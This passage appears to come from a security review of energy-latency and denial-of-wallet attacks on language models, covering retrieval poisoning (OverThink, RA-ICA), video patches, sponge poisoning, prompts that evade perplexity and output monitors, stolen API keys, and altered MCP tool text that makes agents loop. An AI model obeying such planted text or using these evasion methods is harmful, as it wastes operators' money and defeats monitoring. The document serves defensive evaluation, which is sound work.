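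They therefore make a normal answer part of the attacker's goal. Writing *q* for the user's question, *z* for the clean document and *z\** for the altered one, the attacker looks for:

the largest expected number of reasoning tokens for (*q*, *z\**), provided that answer(*q*, *z\**) ≈ answer(*q*, *z*)

The condition compares the two answers. Nothing in it requires the altered document to resemble the clean one.

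Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink on OpenAI's o1 with questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions. Average reasoning length rose from about 920 tokens to 13,500, and every answer remained correct and on topic. Three other attacks they ran for comparison had far less effect on reasoning length and reduced accuracy to between 60% and 80%. On SQuAD, another set of questions, OverThink increased reasoning length up to 46-fold.

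An attacker can plant the same generic text in many pages or write text that fits a particular page. Kumar and colleagues expect filters to recognise the generic kind more easily. In their examples for a question about the first human landing on Mars, reasoning rose from 384 tokens to 10,624 with the generic text, but only to 5,888 with the text written to fit the page. One question is weak evidence, but fitting the text to the page appears to have roughly halved the effect.

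Who might notice the planted text depends on who runs the page. On a wiki, other editors can compare each revision with the previous one, so an added paragraph would stand out however well it was written. Visitors to the attacker's own website have no earlier version to compare, but the attacker has to get the model to read the page in the first place. *CODE* (2026) criticises earlier attacks on reasoning models for neglecting this step.

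In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) include retrieval in their attack, RA-ICA. The planted document has to come up in the search, lengthen the model's output, and leave the answer correct with no sign of tampering. They trained a language model to write such documents and tested several versions of the attack on 100 questions.

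Two of the versions show how these aims conflict. In one, the document contradicts known facts, so the target model has to work out what is true. In the other, the model writing the document gets only the three aims and chooses its own method. "Hidden" in the table is the share of all questions for which the system retrieved the document and the output showed no trace of manipulation.

| Target model | Tokens, contradictions | Hidden, contradictions | Tokens, free choice | Hidden, free choice |
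|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.12× | 21% | 7.55× | 68% |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.52× | 57% | 1.22× | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.22× | 43% | 1.03× | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.90× | 29% | 1.18× | 73% |

The attack increases token use up to 13.12-fold, according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results don't support the summary's claim that the answer isn't degraded. In that test, the system retrieved the planted document for 85% of the questions, but it both retrieved the document and answered correctly for only 64%. About a quarter of the successful retrievals led to a wrong answer, and about three quarters left signs of manipulation that a reader might notice.

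The free-choice version was much harder to notice. On GPT-5 it kept the answer correct for 77% of all questions, or 94% of those where the system retrieved the document. But it was also much weaker. On the other three models it added at most 22% to the token count, so an attacker who insisted on normal-looking answers achieved very little there. Another language model judged both correctness and concealment, so real users might notice more or less than these figures indicate.

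OverThink and RA-ICA both show that an attacker who depends on other people's questions has to care about the answer. An attacker who types the prompt doesn't, because nobody else reads the reply. The same applies to text planted in the tools that AI agents use, where the aim is usually to increase the bill.

### Scenes in front of a camera

Anyone nearby can look at the street a camera is filming, but they have no untouched version to compare it with. Streets are full of stickers, posters and graffiti, so an attacker only needs something people would ignore.

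*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that answer questions about video. One example is driver assistance, where a model watches the road and normally answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the driver needs to take over. The attack puts a patch of crafted pixels in the corner of every frame, where it won't cover cars or traffic lights, and this makes the model write hundreds of tokens. The researchers optimise the patch once on a set of videos and can then use it on others.

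One experiment used Qwen3-VL and a set of driving videos to compare patches of several sizes against faint noise added within a limit. Without an attack, the answers were two tokens long.

| Change to each frame | Tokens in the answer | Added time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Faint added noise | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| Patch of 48 × 48 pixels | 94.5 | 3.83 |
| Patch of 96 × 96 pixels | 172.6 | 6.74 |
| Patch of 224 × 224 pixels | 307.8 | 11.92 |

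The faint noise had no effect on the length of the answer. Tang and colleagues explain that video models combine information from many frames, which dilutes small changes before they reach the part of the model that writes the answer. A solid patch survives this dilution, so a limit on the size of each pixel change would have stopped the attack here. Their general description of the attack includes such a limit, but the patch they use replaces the pixels outright.

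The headline increase of more than 205-fold in tokens comes from a model whose answers normally have two tokens, so its answers under attack average only about 411 tokens. The paper also reports a 15.5-fold increase in latency on Qwen3-VL, but its own results show the time rising from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, an increase of 15.4 seconds, or about 97-fold. The added seconds matter more than either ratio to a driver who may need to take over.

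Tang and colleagues inserted the patch digitally, so their test fits an attacker who can tamper with the video feed. A patch printed on a wall would change in size, angle and brightness in the camera's view as the car moved. When they put the patch at random positions, the answers still averaged 104 tokens, which suggests that the attack would tolerate some movement. This result doesn't show whether it would also tolerate the other changes.

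The survey by Gu and colleagues describes other attacks that could reach a model through a real camera. DetStorm, an attack on object detectors, increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Groundswell suggests a sticker on the lens or a projection onto a surface ahead of the car, but it too tested only digital images.

Groundswell also disrupted the detector's output. The version that pushed the detector past its 30-millisecond deadline preserved only 18% of the objects it had originally found. With a milder version, the detector kept 64% of them but met the deadline. The only version that made the system late would therefore also have made it miss most of the objects, giving a driver or safety monitor a reason besides the delay to notice a problem.

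### Training data and finished models

An attacker who interferes with training may not need to alter any input later. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) consider a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer supplies the training pictures and states how accurate the model must be, then tests the returned model on pictures the trainer has never seen.

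Normal training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The malicious trainer adds a second aim:

minimise: classification error − λ × number of active neurons

A neuron is active if its output isn't zero. Chips that skip zeros do more work when more neurons are active. λ determines how much the trainer favours activating more neurons over accuracy. The trainer can apply this aim to only a small share of the training samples.

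The trainer, who controls the whole process, leaves the pictures unchanged and alters only what the model learns from them. Inspecting the pictures would therefore reveal nothing wrong, but the customer can still inspect the finished model.

It would usually pass an accuracy test. When the second aim was applied to 5% of the samples, a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.3% to 91.4%, while its energy use rose by 13%. On a set of celebrity photographs, the larger VGG16 classifier's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2%, and its energy use rose by 54%. The researchers estimated energy with a simulator of a chip that skips zeros. An ordinary GPU generally doesn't skip them, so the increase there could be much smaller.

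Energy use also has a limit. The clean VGG16 used 62.7% of the energy it would need if the chip skipped nothing, so no attack of this kind could raise its energy use by more than about 59%. The poisoned model was close to that limit.

The customer could test energy use as well as accuracy. Cinà and colleagues show that the trainer can respond by lowering λ until the model meets the customer's limit, which weakens the attack. Choosing a useful limit is also hard because normal energy use varies. Across the models and image datasets they tested, clean models used between 62.7% and 76.7% of the unoptimised energy. To learn what is normal for a particular model, the customer would have to train a clean copy, which is the work they wanted to outsource.

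With partial control, what others can inspect depends on what the attacker contributes. Someone who adds pictures to a shared collection must expect others to look at them. In federated learning, participants train on their own data, which nobody else sees, and send the resulting model changes to the organiser, who can examine them. Cinà and colleagues suggest that sponge poisoning could work in this setting because a few malicious updates are enough. Their experiments limited the share of samples the attacker controlled, but used ordinary training rather than a real federated system.

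A backdoor is harder for the customer to detect, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* that attackers also try to poison as few samples as possible. Sponge poisoning increases energy use on every picture, so a customer with a reliable baseline could detect it with ordinary test pictures. A backdoor designed to waste energy would pass the same test unless one of the pictures contained the trigger.

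An attacker can also alter the weights of a model after training. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that used Rowhammer, a technique for flipping bits in a computer's memory, to slow down an object detector. Flipping 31 bits increased latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds, or 20.4-fold. Because an exact original of the weights exists, a maintainer can detect changes by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the weights. Even one flipped bit changes the checksum. But this attack alters the copy in the running computer's memory, not the stored file, so the maintainer would have to check the copy in memory.

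### Does the input have to resemble a clean one?

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues state that inputs someone can inspect must closely resemble the clean original. This fairly describes how researchers have designed their attacks. Of the 19 attacks on trained models that the survey lists, 15 target only computer vision, where limiting pixel change has long been standard practice.

The survey's statement is less accurate as a description of what attackers need. Verbose Images stays within the limit, but an attacker who uploads the picture gains nothing by doing so. ChronoPatch and VidDoS use patches that a viewer may well see. OverThink and RA-ICA add text to documents, and they need the answer to be correct, not the document to be unchanged. Hidden Tail fits the statement best, because an unsuspecting person looks at the picture. Even that person usually has no original to compare it with, so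 the picture only has to look normal, not closely resemble the original.

An altered input's close resemblance to the original matters when the observer has both and compares them. A photographer might recognise a doctored copy of their own picture, and a wiki editor can see exactly what changed. Observers can look at an input much more often than they can compare it with the original, but the survey's statement does not distinguish between the two.

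The difference affects how an evaluator should test a service. Suppose the service runs Qwen2.5-VL and accepts pictures from the public. An evaluator who tried Hidden Tail only at 8/255 would record no successes and might conclude that the service was safe. But the same attack succeeded 72% of the time at 64/255, and an attacker uploading their own pictures would have no reason to use a smaller perturbation.

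## Testing whether automated detection catches the attack

Nobody at a busy service reads most of the requests, so if an attack is detected early, software will usually be what detects it. Software and people react to different things, so whether a prompt looks strange to an evaluator doesn't show whether a filter would flag it.

*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to mix up maths problems until the facts no longer fit the question, which leads reasoning models to repeat the same reasoning. Anyone who read such a problem would see that it makes no sense, but each sentence is plain English, so a filter that checks for improbable wording may not flag it. A filter can also score a server log or a paragraph in a rare language as gibberish, even though it looks normal to the person who pasted it in. Both people and filters can identify Engorgio's prompts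 as abnormal.

Wang and colleagues did not test a detector, but they recommend that operators watch the reasoning for repeated self-correction and limit the tokens each user can consume. Their headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase in output, compares the longest answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1, on competition maths problems (12,206 tokens against 467). On the same problems, average length rose about 25-fold on DeepSeek-R1 but only 3.6- to 4.2-fold on the other three models. In ten further runs from different starting problems, the average rose 8.1-fold.

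### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | What it examines | When it acts | Computation spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The wording of the prompt | Before the main model starts | One pass of a small model over the prompt |
| Request classifier | The meaning of the prompt | Before the main model starts | One call to a second model |
| Length predictor | The prompt, or the main model's internal values after reading it | Before the first output token | At most the prefill |
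| Output monitor | The reasoning and answer so far | During generation | All tokens generated so far, plus the monitor's own work |

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is. For a prompt of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)]

A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, each token was about as hard for the scoring model to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags any prompt above it. The check takes little computation and works well on random characters. The score depends on the scoring model and on the prompt's length, because later tokens are easier to predict with more context.

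A request classifier labels each request as normal or malicious based on its content. It can be a model trained on examples or a general language model given instructions. A classifier could detect that a question is unrelated to the facts that precede it. But it has to predict how a different model will respond, and using a large model to check every short question may take more computation than answering it.

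A length predictor estimates how many tokens an answer will need. Some of the most detailed accuracy figures come from a tool built for attackers. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how long a reasoning model's reasoning would be, using the model's internal values after it had processed the prompt. On new prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation. Given two prompts, the network picked the one with the longer answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

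These figures exclude every answer that reached the test's 16,384-token limit, the ones a defender would most want to predict. The prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds, while generating the answers took between 23 and 191 seconds. That prediction time probably excludes the large model's pass over the prompt, which a defender's server has to make anyway. A bigger problem is that a predictor estimates only length, so it can't separate a student's hard question from a hostile one when both need 15,000 tokens.

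An output monitor has the most evidence but acts last. Liu and colleagues tested one that read the first 2,000 tokens of each response. Responses to ReasoningBomb's prompts averaged about 19,700 tokens on the model in that test, so stopping generation at that point would save about 90% of the tokens. A monitor that waits for the complete response saves no tokens on that request, although the operator can still act against the account. Reading more of the response before deciding gives the monitor more evidence but lets the attack use more computation.

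### Miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a detector works:

miss rate = hostile requests not flagged ÷ all hostile requests

false-alarm rate = ordinary requests flagged ÷ all ordinary requests

An operator can always lower a detector's miss rate by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A filter that flags every input, for example, misses no attacks but also flags every legitimate request. An attack's stealth against automated detection is therefore its miss rate against a named detector at a stated false-alarm rate. Papers on attacks often report the miss rate, under the name "bypass rate", but give much less information about false alarms.

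To measure both, an evaluator needs two separate samples of ordinary requests. The evaluator uses the first to set the threshold, for example so that it flags one request in 1,000, and the second to check that the false-alarm rate holds on requests that weren't used to set it. Both samples should come from the service's own traffic and include the requests most likely to cause false alarms, such as code, long documents, less common languages and hard maths.

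Liu and colleagues set their perplexity threshold at the highest score in a sample of 100 ordinary questions, all short and factual. No question in that sample can trigger a false alarm, so the lack of false alarms there is no evidence that the filter is accurate. A new question of the same kind has a 1 in 101 chance, or about 1%, of scoring above the threshold. The chance could be much higher for other kinds of request.

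Zero false alarms in a small test is weak evidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. If a detector flags none of *n* independently sampled ordinary requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). *PD^3F* (2025), a defence that scores requests by the resources they are likely to use, reports no false alarms on ordinary requests. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 ordinary requests with no alarm.

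The evaluator should also let the attacker respond to the detector. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can optimise against a detector's errors, so detection tends to get worse after deployment. In one image test described in their survey, researchers adapted GateDrain to twelve ways of cleaning up images, and the share of hostile images passed to the cloud returned to at least 99.8% in every case. A miss rate measured only with old attack prompts is therefore likely to be too low.

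### AutoDoS: one attack, opposite results

*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoDoS, which generates long, coherent requests for an attacker who can see only a model's answers. On all eleven models tested, the answers to these requests reached the output limit, between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, and were more than seven times as long as answers to normal requests.

The paper is better known for a 250-fold increase in latency. That is the largest of four figures, measured on a server with two consumer graphics cards. The other three models showed increases of about 20-, 104- and 106-fold. Latency in these results is the inverse of throughput, so it measures the average time between finished requests, not how long users waited. Total access time rose 18-fold, from 15.4 seconds to 277.2, which is still a severe slowdown. Eight simultaneous AutoDoS requests also crashed the server,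 whereas 64 ordinary ones used 45% of its memory.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a perplexity filter with three different scoring models. They set each threshold at the highest score among ordinary requests, which ranged from 26.0 to 30.5. The AutoDoS prompts scored between 3.1 and 3.6, so the filter missed all of them. A gibberish prompt from an earlier attack, by contrast, scored between 15,024 and 32,304.

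But Liu and colleagues' own input check flagged every AutoDoS prompt they tested. The check combined a perplexity filter with a classifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and flagged a prompt if either one did. The published rate is for the two together, so the classifier may have caught prompts that the perplexity filter alone would have missed. The perplexity filters also differed. Liu and colleagues scored prompts with GPT-2, an old model that can process only 1,024 tokens at once, while the AutoDoS prompts in their test averaged 5,215. An operator therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured for AutoDoS with one detector will hold for another.

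A detector could also flag prompts that are unusually easy to predict, a check that neither team's threshold included. To find out whether scores of 3.1 to 3.6 are unusually low, an evaluator would have to compare AutoDoS prompts with ordinary documents of the same length, since long texts tend to score lower than short questions.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for prompts that resemble one another, which could expose an attacker who sends many versions of the same request. They measured similarity by compressing pairs of texts together, and used the most similar pair of ordinary requests as the threshold. No pair of AutoDoS prompts was that similar. But the test favoured the attacker, because 100 ordinary requests contain 4,950 pairs while ten attack prompts contain only 45, and the larger set of pairs will usually include a closer match.

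Checking the output was no more successful. The target models mostly classified their own answers to AutoDoS prompts as benign, and the monitor in Liu and colleagues' test flagged only 13.3% of those answers.

### ReasoningBomb: barely distinguishable from hard maths

ReasoningBomb uses a trained language model to write short, coherent problems that make reasoning models generate very long outputs. The most effective version led to an average of 18,759 tokens per request across ten models. That is six to seven times as many as for everyday questions, but only 1.6 times as many as for problems from AIME, an American maths competition for school students.

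Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect on a server with eight A100 GPUs and an output limit of about 32,000 tokens. When one request in ten was hostile, the server completed 4.3 ordinary requests a minute instead of 8.5, and the hostile ones took up 64% of its computing time. When one in a hundred was hostile, the hostile requests took up 21%. The simulated server handled one request at a time, so a server that runs requests in batches would probably slow down less.

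The table shows their detection results on the model Qwen3-32B. The first two rows are ordinary questions, so any alarms there are false.

| Requests | Average tokens generated | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the first 2,000 tokens | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,394 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME problems | 12,662 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 199 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
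| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100.0% | 13.3% | 100.0% |
| Problems from an untrained generator | 14,470 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| ReasoningBomb | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The detectors together missed 98.4% of the ReasoningBomb requests. The output monitor flagged 1.3% of them and 1.1% of the AIME problems, so it did hardly better than flagging responses at random. This comparison is imprecise because the 1.1% is probably a single run out of 90.

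ReasoningBomb did not need its training to evade the detectors. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions and no special training wrote problems that were just as hard to detect and led to nearly three quarters as many tokens. Anyone can write a coherent hard problem, and the detectors were unlikely to flag one. The classifier's instructions listed complex reasoning tasks as normal requests, and a service for students or programmers would have to treat them the same way.

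Engorgio's row shows why an evaluator should record how much computation each request uses as well as whether the detector flagged it. The detectors caught every Engorgio prompt, but on this model those prompts produced only 199 tokens on average, far fewer than an ordinary factual question, so blocking them saved almost no computation. In a pool with equal numbers of Engorgio and ReasoningBomb requests, the detectors would catch about half of the requests, but those would account for less than 3% of the tokens.

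These results are good evidence against the detectors tested, which used one general-purpose model and a simple filter. Gu and colleagues caution against generalizing the results to every future detector. A classifier trained on the service's own traffic, or a monitor that reads more than 2,000 tokens, might do better.

### Requests with nothing to hide

Much of the research on attacks that lengthen answers has looked for changes to an input that delay the end-of-sequence token. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, ACL 2026) shows that such changes are often unnecessary. Chen and colleagues collected ordinary-looking instructions that set impractical and meaningless tasks, starting with examples written by people and using several AI agents to produce more varied ones. These instructions consistently triggered excessive generation in a wide range of open and commercial models. They worked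 even better when combined with jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's refusals. Chen and colleagues also found that existing defences had significant limitations.

Other work also suggests this. *BenchOverflow* (2026) collects nine kinds of plain-text request that lead models to write far too much. None of them uses code, jailbreaks or special tokens. In the EOGen tests described earlier, an automated search produced only 1.4 times as many tokens as asking the model never to stop.

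NaturalSloth undermines the contrast between hidden attacks, which make changes people can't see, and visible attacks, which look strange. Its requests are in plain view but look like ordinary requests, so a perplexity filter has no odd wording to flag. The only thing wrong with the requests is that nobody would have a use for the results.

A detector would therefore have to determine whether the user wants the answer, and the text of the request doesn't always show that. One person might ask for a list of 2,000 test addresses to check software, and another might send the same words to waste the operator's money. A detector that uses only the text must flag both requests or neither. Telling them apart requires information from outside the request, such as the account's other activity.

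### How rare attacks swamp the alerts

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests will raise 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is an attack, and a moderator who spent a minute on each would need about 168 hours to review them all.

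If *h* is the hostile share of traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are true = *hd* ÷ [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

The result changes sharply with the size of the attack:

| Hostile requests per million | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

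The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alerts to be true when only 100 requests are hostile. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert.

An operator could skip the review and block every flagged request automatically, but here that would turn away 1% of legitimate requests to prevent only a small share of the output. At the average lengths from the Qwen3-32B test, 100 ReasoningBomb requests would generate about 2 million tokens. The ordinary requests would generate about 1.4 billion if they were all short factual questions, so the attack would account for 0.14% of the output.

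If 100,000 of every million requests were hostile, the attack would account for about 61% of all tokens. The same detector would block 99% of the hostile requests and still turn away 1% of ordinary ones. A larger share of alerts is therefore correct when an attack is large enough to threaten the service, provided that the detector catches 99% of hostile requests. At the 1.6% detection rate that Liu and colleagues measured for ReasoningBomb, with false alarms still at 1%, it would catch 1,600 hostile requests and flag 9,000 ordinary ones.

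The false alarms wouldn't fall evenly on users. Someone who works on hard proofs or writes in an uncommon language may trigger the filter every day. An average false-alarm rate of 1% can mean most people never notice the filter and a few can hardly use the service, so the evaluator should also measure the rate for different groups of users.

### What imperfect detection is good for

A detector that misses most hostile requests can still expose an account that sends many of them. Suppose a detector catches one in five hostile requests and flags 1% of ordinary ones, and the operator reviews any account with at least five alerts in 50 requests. If the errors are independent, 98% of accounts that send only hostile requests will reach five alerts, compared with about one in 7,000 ordinary accounts. The figure for ordinary accounts is optimistic because someone whose normal work triggers the detector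 will trigger it repeatedly. The operator should set the alert threshold by testing it on real accounts.

Output monitors are more useful against repeated attacks than they look when judged on a single request. An operator who identifies an attack only after the answer is complete can't recover that computation, but can still ban the account and avoid the next 100 attacks. The operator can also compare requests, which forces the attacker to put effort into varying them.

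Detection can also make the simplest attacks useless. A perplexity filter will stop most random text, so the attacker has to find coherent prompts that work on the target. A search that takes thousands of queries, like the one against Azure's translator, can attract attention, but the genetic-algorithm attack needed only about 60 queries per model. An attacker can also run the search on a small open model instead of the target, but the average increase is then smaller, between 1.7- and 8.1-fold on the four large models tested.

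Banning accounts hinders an attacker only if new ones take money or time to obtain. Liu and colleagues envisage an attacker who works through many free-trial or subscription accounts. If the operator bans an account after five alerts, a detector that catches one hostile request in five allows an average of about 25 hostile requests per account, so an attacker who wants to send 10,000 needs about 400 accounts. At the 1.6% detection rate for ReasoningBomb, each account lasts for about 310 requests, and the attacker needs only about 32 accounts. Requiring a payment card or a verified phone number can make accounts more expensive, but an attacker using ReasoningBomb will still get far more requests out of each one. Against attacks like that, the operator needs an enforced limit that works whether or not the detector recognises the request.

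## When the aim is a larger bill rather than an outage

An attacker can also try to run up the victim's bill while the service keeps working, which security researchers call denial of wallet. This attacker needs requests to succeed, because the bill stops growing if the service stops answering. Slow answers don't help either, because they may lead users to complain and the operator to investigate.

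### From tokens to money

Developers who build on a commercial model usually pay by the token, at one price for tokens the model reads and a higher price for tokens it generates. The damage from one request is then:

added cost = (extra input tokens × input price) + (extra output tokens × output price) + extra tool fees

Token count is an imperfect proxy for energy, but it is what the provider charges for. An attacker trying to raise the bill can ignore energy use, because a 4,000-token answer usually costs the customer the same whether the server is full or nearly idle.

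Input tokens matter more to the bill than to energy use. In the A100 measurements described earlier, lengthening a prompt from 16 tokens to 2,048 hardly changed the energy used, but the charge for input tokens would rise 128-fold.

The cost of each turn grows as a conversation gets longer, because the model processes the whole conversation again every time. SC Media quotes an example from the 2026 list for language-model applications by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In it, the cost per turn rises from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100, and no single request triggers a rate limit.

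If the cost rose in equal steps, the whole conversation would cost about $25, compared with 10 cents if every turn cost as much as the first. The last 25 turns would account for 44% of the total. Ten such conversations would cost $250, which fits OWASP's statement that many sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars.

Ordinary chat would probably not produce a rise as steep as the one in OWASP's example, where turn 100 costs 500 times as much as turn 1. If every turn added as much text as the first, turn 100 would cost at most 100 times as much, so later turns in the example must add more text, such as documents or the results of tool calls. Many providers also charge less for text they have recently processed. But an evaluator who measured only single requests would still miss the increase, so cost needs to be measured over the whole session.

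### Who pays for the extra tokens

An attacker who uses their own per-token account pays for every token they waste, and the provider earns money from those tokens as long as it has spare capacity. A denial-of-wallet attack therefore works only when someone other than the attacker pays for the tokens.

| Arrangement | Who bears the extra cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has a per-token account | The attacker | None on others, if the provider has spare capacity |
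| The attacker uses a free public chatbot whose owner pays a provider per token | The application's owner | A larger bill |
| A thief uses a stolen key | The key's owner, unless somebody refunds them | A larger bill |
| A subscriber's model reads planted text, as in OverThink | The provider, up to the plan's usage limit | The subscriber runs out of allowance early |
| The attacker opens free-tier accounts | Whoever offers the free tier | Higher costs with no extra income |
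| The operator runs a fixed set of its own servers | The operator | More electricity, and possibly slower answers for everyone |

The application's owner is the most exposed in many of these cases. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website pays for the tokens strangers use, while the company that runs the model sells more tokens.

The same is true when a thief obtains an API key, the secret string that tells a provider which account to charge. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. After someone compromised their key in February, they received a bill for $82,314 for two days' use. The bill was about 457 times their usual monthly total, and the daily charges were about 6,900 times their usual rate. Google responded that customers are responsible for securing their credentials.

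The party that receives the bill may not bear the final loss. In October 2026, intruders broke into Railway, a company that hosts applications, and ran up an estimated $740,000 in charges on its customers' AI keys. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, Amazon and Google began to issue refunds, OpenAI was reviewing claims case by case, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, refused. Railway said it would cover whatever the providers did not. The loss could therefore fall on the customer, the provider or the hosting company, depending on which provider's key the intruders used.

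When a provider gives a customer free credit, the provider bears the cost of an attack, and the customer can lose the incentive to monitor usage. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that a thief used one of its keys to consume about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

### A drain lasts until somebody stops it

Users notice an outage within minutes and tell the operator. Nobody who is waiting for a chatbot's reply can see what it cost, so a drain can continue until someone looks at the spending:

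total loss = added cost per hour × hours until somebody stops it

Because of the second factor, stealth matters more here than in an attempt to cause an immediate outage. The attacker has to avoid attention in the usage records, whatever the requests look like. The clearest example is a stolen key, because the thief can send ordinary requests. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes people using stolen access for school essays, among other things. A moderator would see nothing wrong with a request for an essay, but the account's owner would still have to pay for it.

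Criminals who resell stolen access do try to keep it from standing out in these records. According to Dark Reading, resellers spread their customers' requests over dozens or hundreds of accounts because an unusually large bill would probably raise an alarm. The security company Sysdig found one service that held 55 keys for DeepSeek alone. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw another group test stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts.

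But speed can make up for a lack of stealth. In one of Google's cases, a thief who supplied a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. The table compares this with the two cases above.

| Case | Reported value of the usage | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's supplier | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 |
| The developers in Mexico | $82,314 | 2 days | About $1,700 |
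| METR | About $600,000 | 3 weeks | About $1,200 |

Jet Night's supplier did more damage in a working day than METR's thief did in three weeks. An attacker who can spend that quickly only needs to go unnoticed for an afternoon. If the account limits how fast money can be spent, the attacker needs more time and therefore more stealth.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the rate of spending. The calls in the Jet Night case cost about $2 each. The security company Wiz watched attackers make about 2.5 million calls with two other stolen keys, and iTnews puts the likely cost at more than $100,000, or at least 4 cents a call. An alert based on the number of calls would have reacted more strongly to the cheaper attack.

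METR's thief probably needed little effort to stay hidden. METR regularly runs large evaluations, so heavy use and strange error messages were normal, and its dashboard did not show all users the requests that the provider rejected for exceeding a rate limit. The free credits also meant that spending had no natural ceiling, and METR could not set a limit on that kind of key.

Whether a drain stands out therefore depends on the account. Suppose a company normally spends $1,000 a day on AI, give or take $200. A drain of $200 a day would look like a run of busy days and would cost $73,000 over a year. On the account in Mexico, which normally spent about $6 a day, the same drain would have multiplied daily spending by 34. An evaluator who says that a drain is hard to notice should state the normal spending, how much it varies, who checked it, and how often.

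Often nobody is checking for attacks that raise the bill. SC Media quotes a blog post by Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, who writes that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance departments rarely review prompts. A security analyst could look through the requests and find no sign of an attack, while an accountant could see the higher bill and assume the product had become popular.

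### Altered tools that multiply an agent's work

Someone with a stolen key can raise the victim's bill by sending more requests. An attacker can also make each of the victim's own requests cost more, which is the form of denial of wallet closest to an energy-latency attack. The targets are often agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps and calls outside tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing a tool to a model and exchanging messages with it.

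Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied an attacker who controls one such tool server. The attacker can change only the text the server shows the agent, not the user's request, the agent or the model. The altered text leads the agent to call the tool repeatedly and write a long message each time. The server then returns the genuine result, and the agent completes the task.

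The repeated calls get around the ceiling that an output limit places on ordinary attacks. A model's output limit applies each time the model generates text, and an agent does this many times for one task:

largest possible factor = number of generations × output limit ÷ ordinary length

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per generation. They measured cost in output tokens. The table shows four of the twelve results. The added cost assumes a price of $10 per million output tokens. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the attack worked and the agent answered correctly.

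| Model and task set | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attacked | Factor | Added cost per task | Tasks solved, normal | Attacked and solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | $0.57 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | $0.68 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | $0.82 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | $0.84 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

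For denial of wallet, the added cost in money is a better measure than the multiplication factor. The headline factor of 658 is the largest of the twelve, but it comes from the test in which the attack produced the fewest tokens. It is so large because Mistral Large needed very few tokens for the normal task. Seed-32B has the smallest factor, yet the attack added almost 50% more to its bill than to Mistral Large's.

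That estimate of the added cost is probably too low, because it leaves out input tokens. Suppose an agent writes 60,000 tokens in six calls of 10,000 each, and the application sends the whole history back to the model after every call. The model then reads 210,000 extra input tokens. If input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens, they add 70% to the 60 cents for the output, or less if the provider discounts repeated text.

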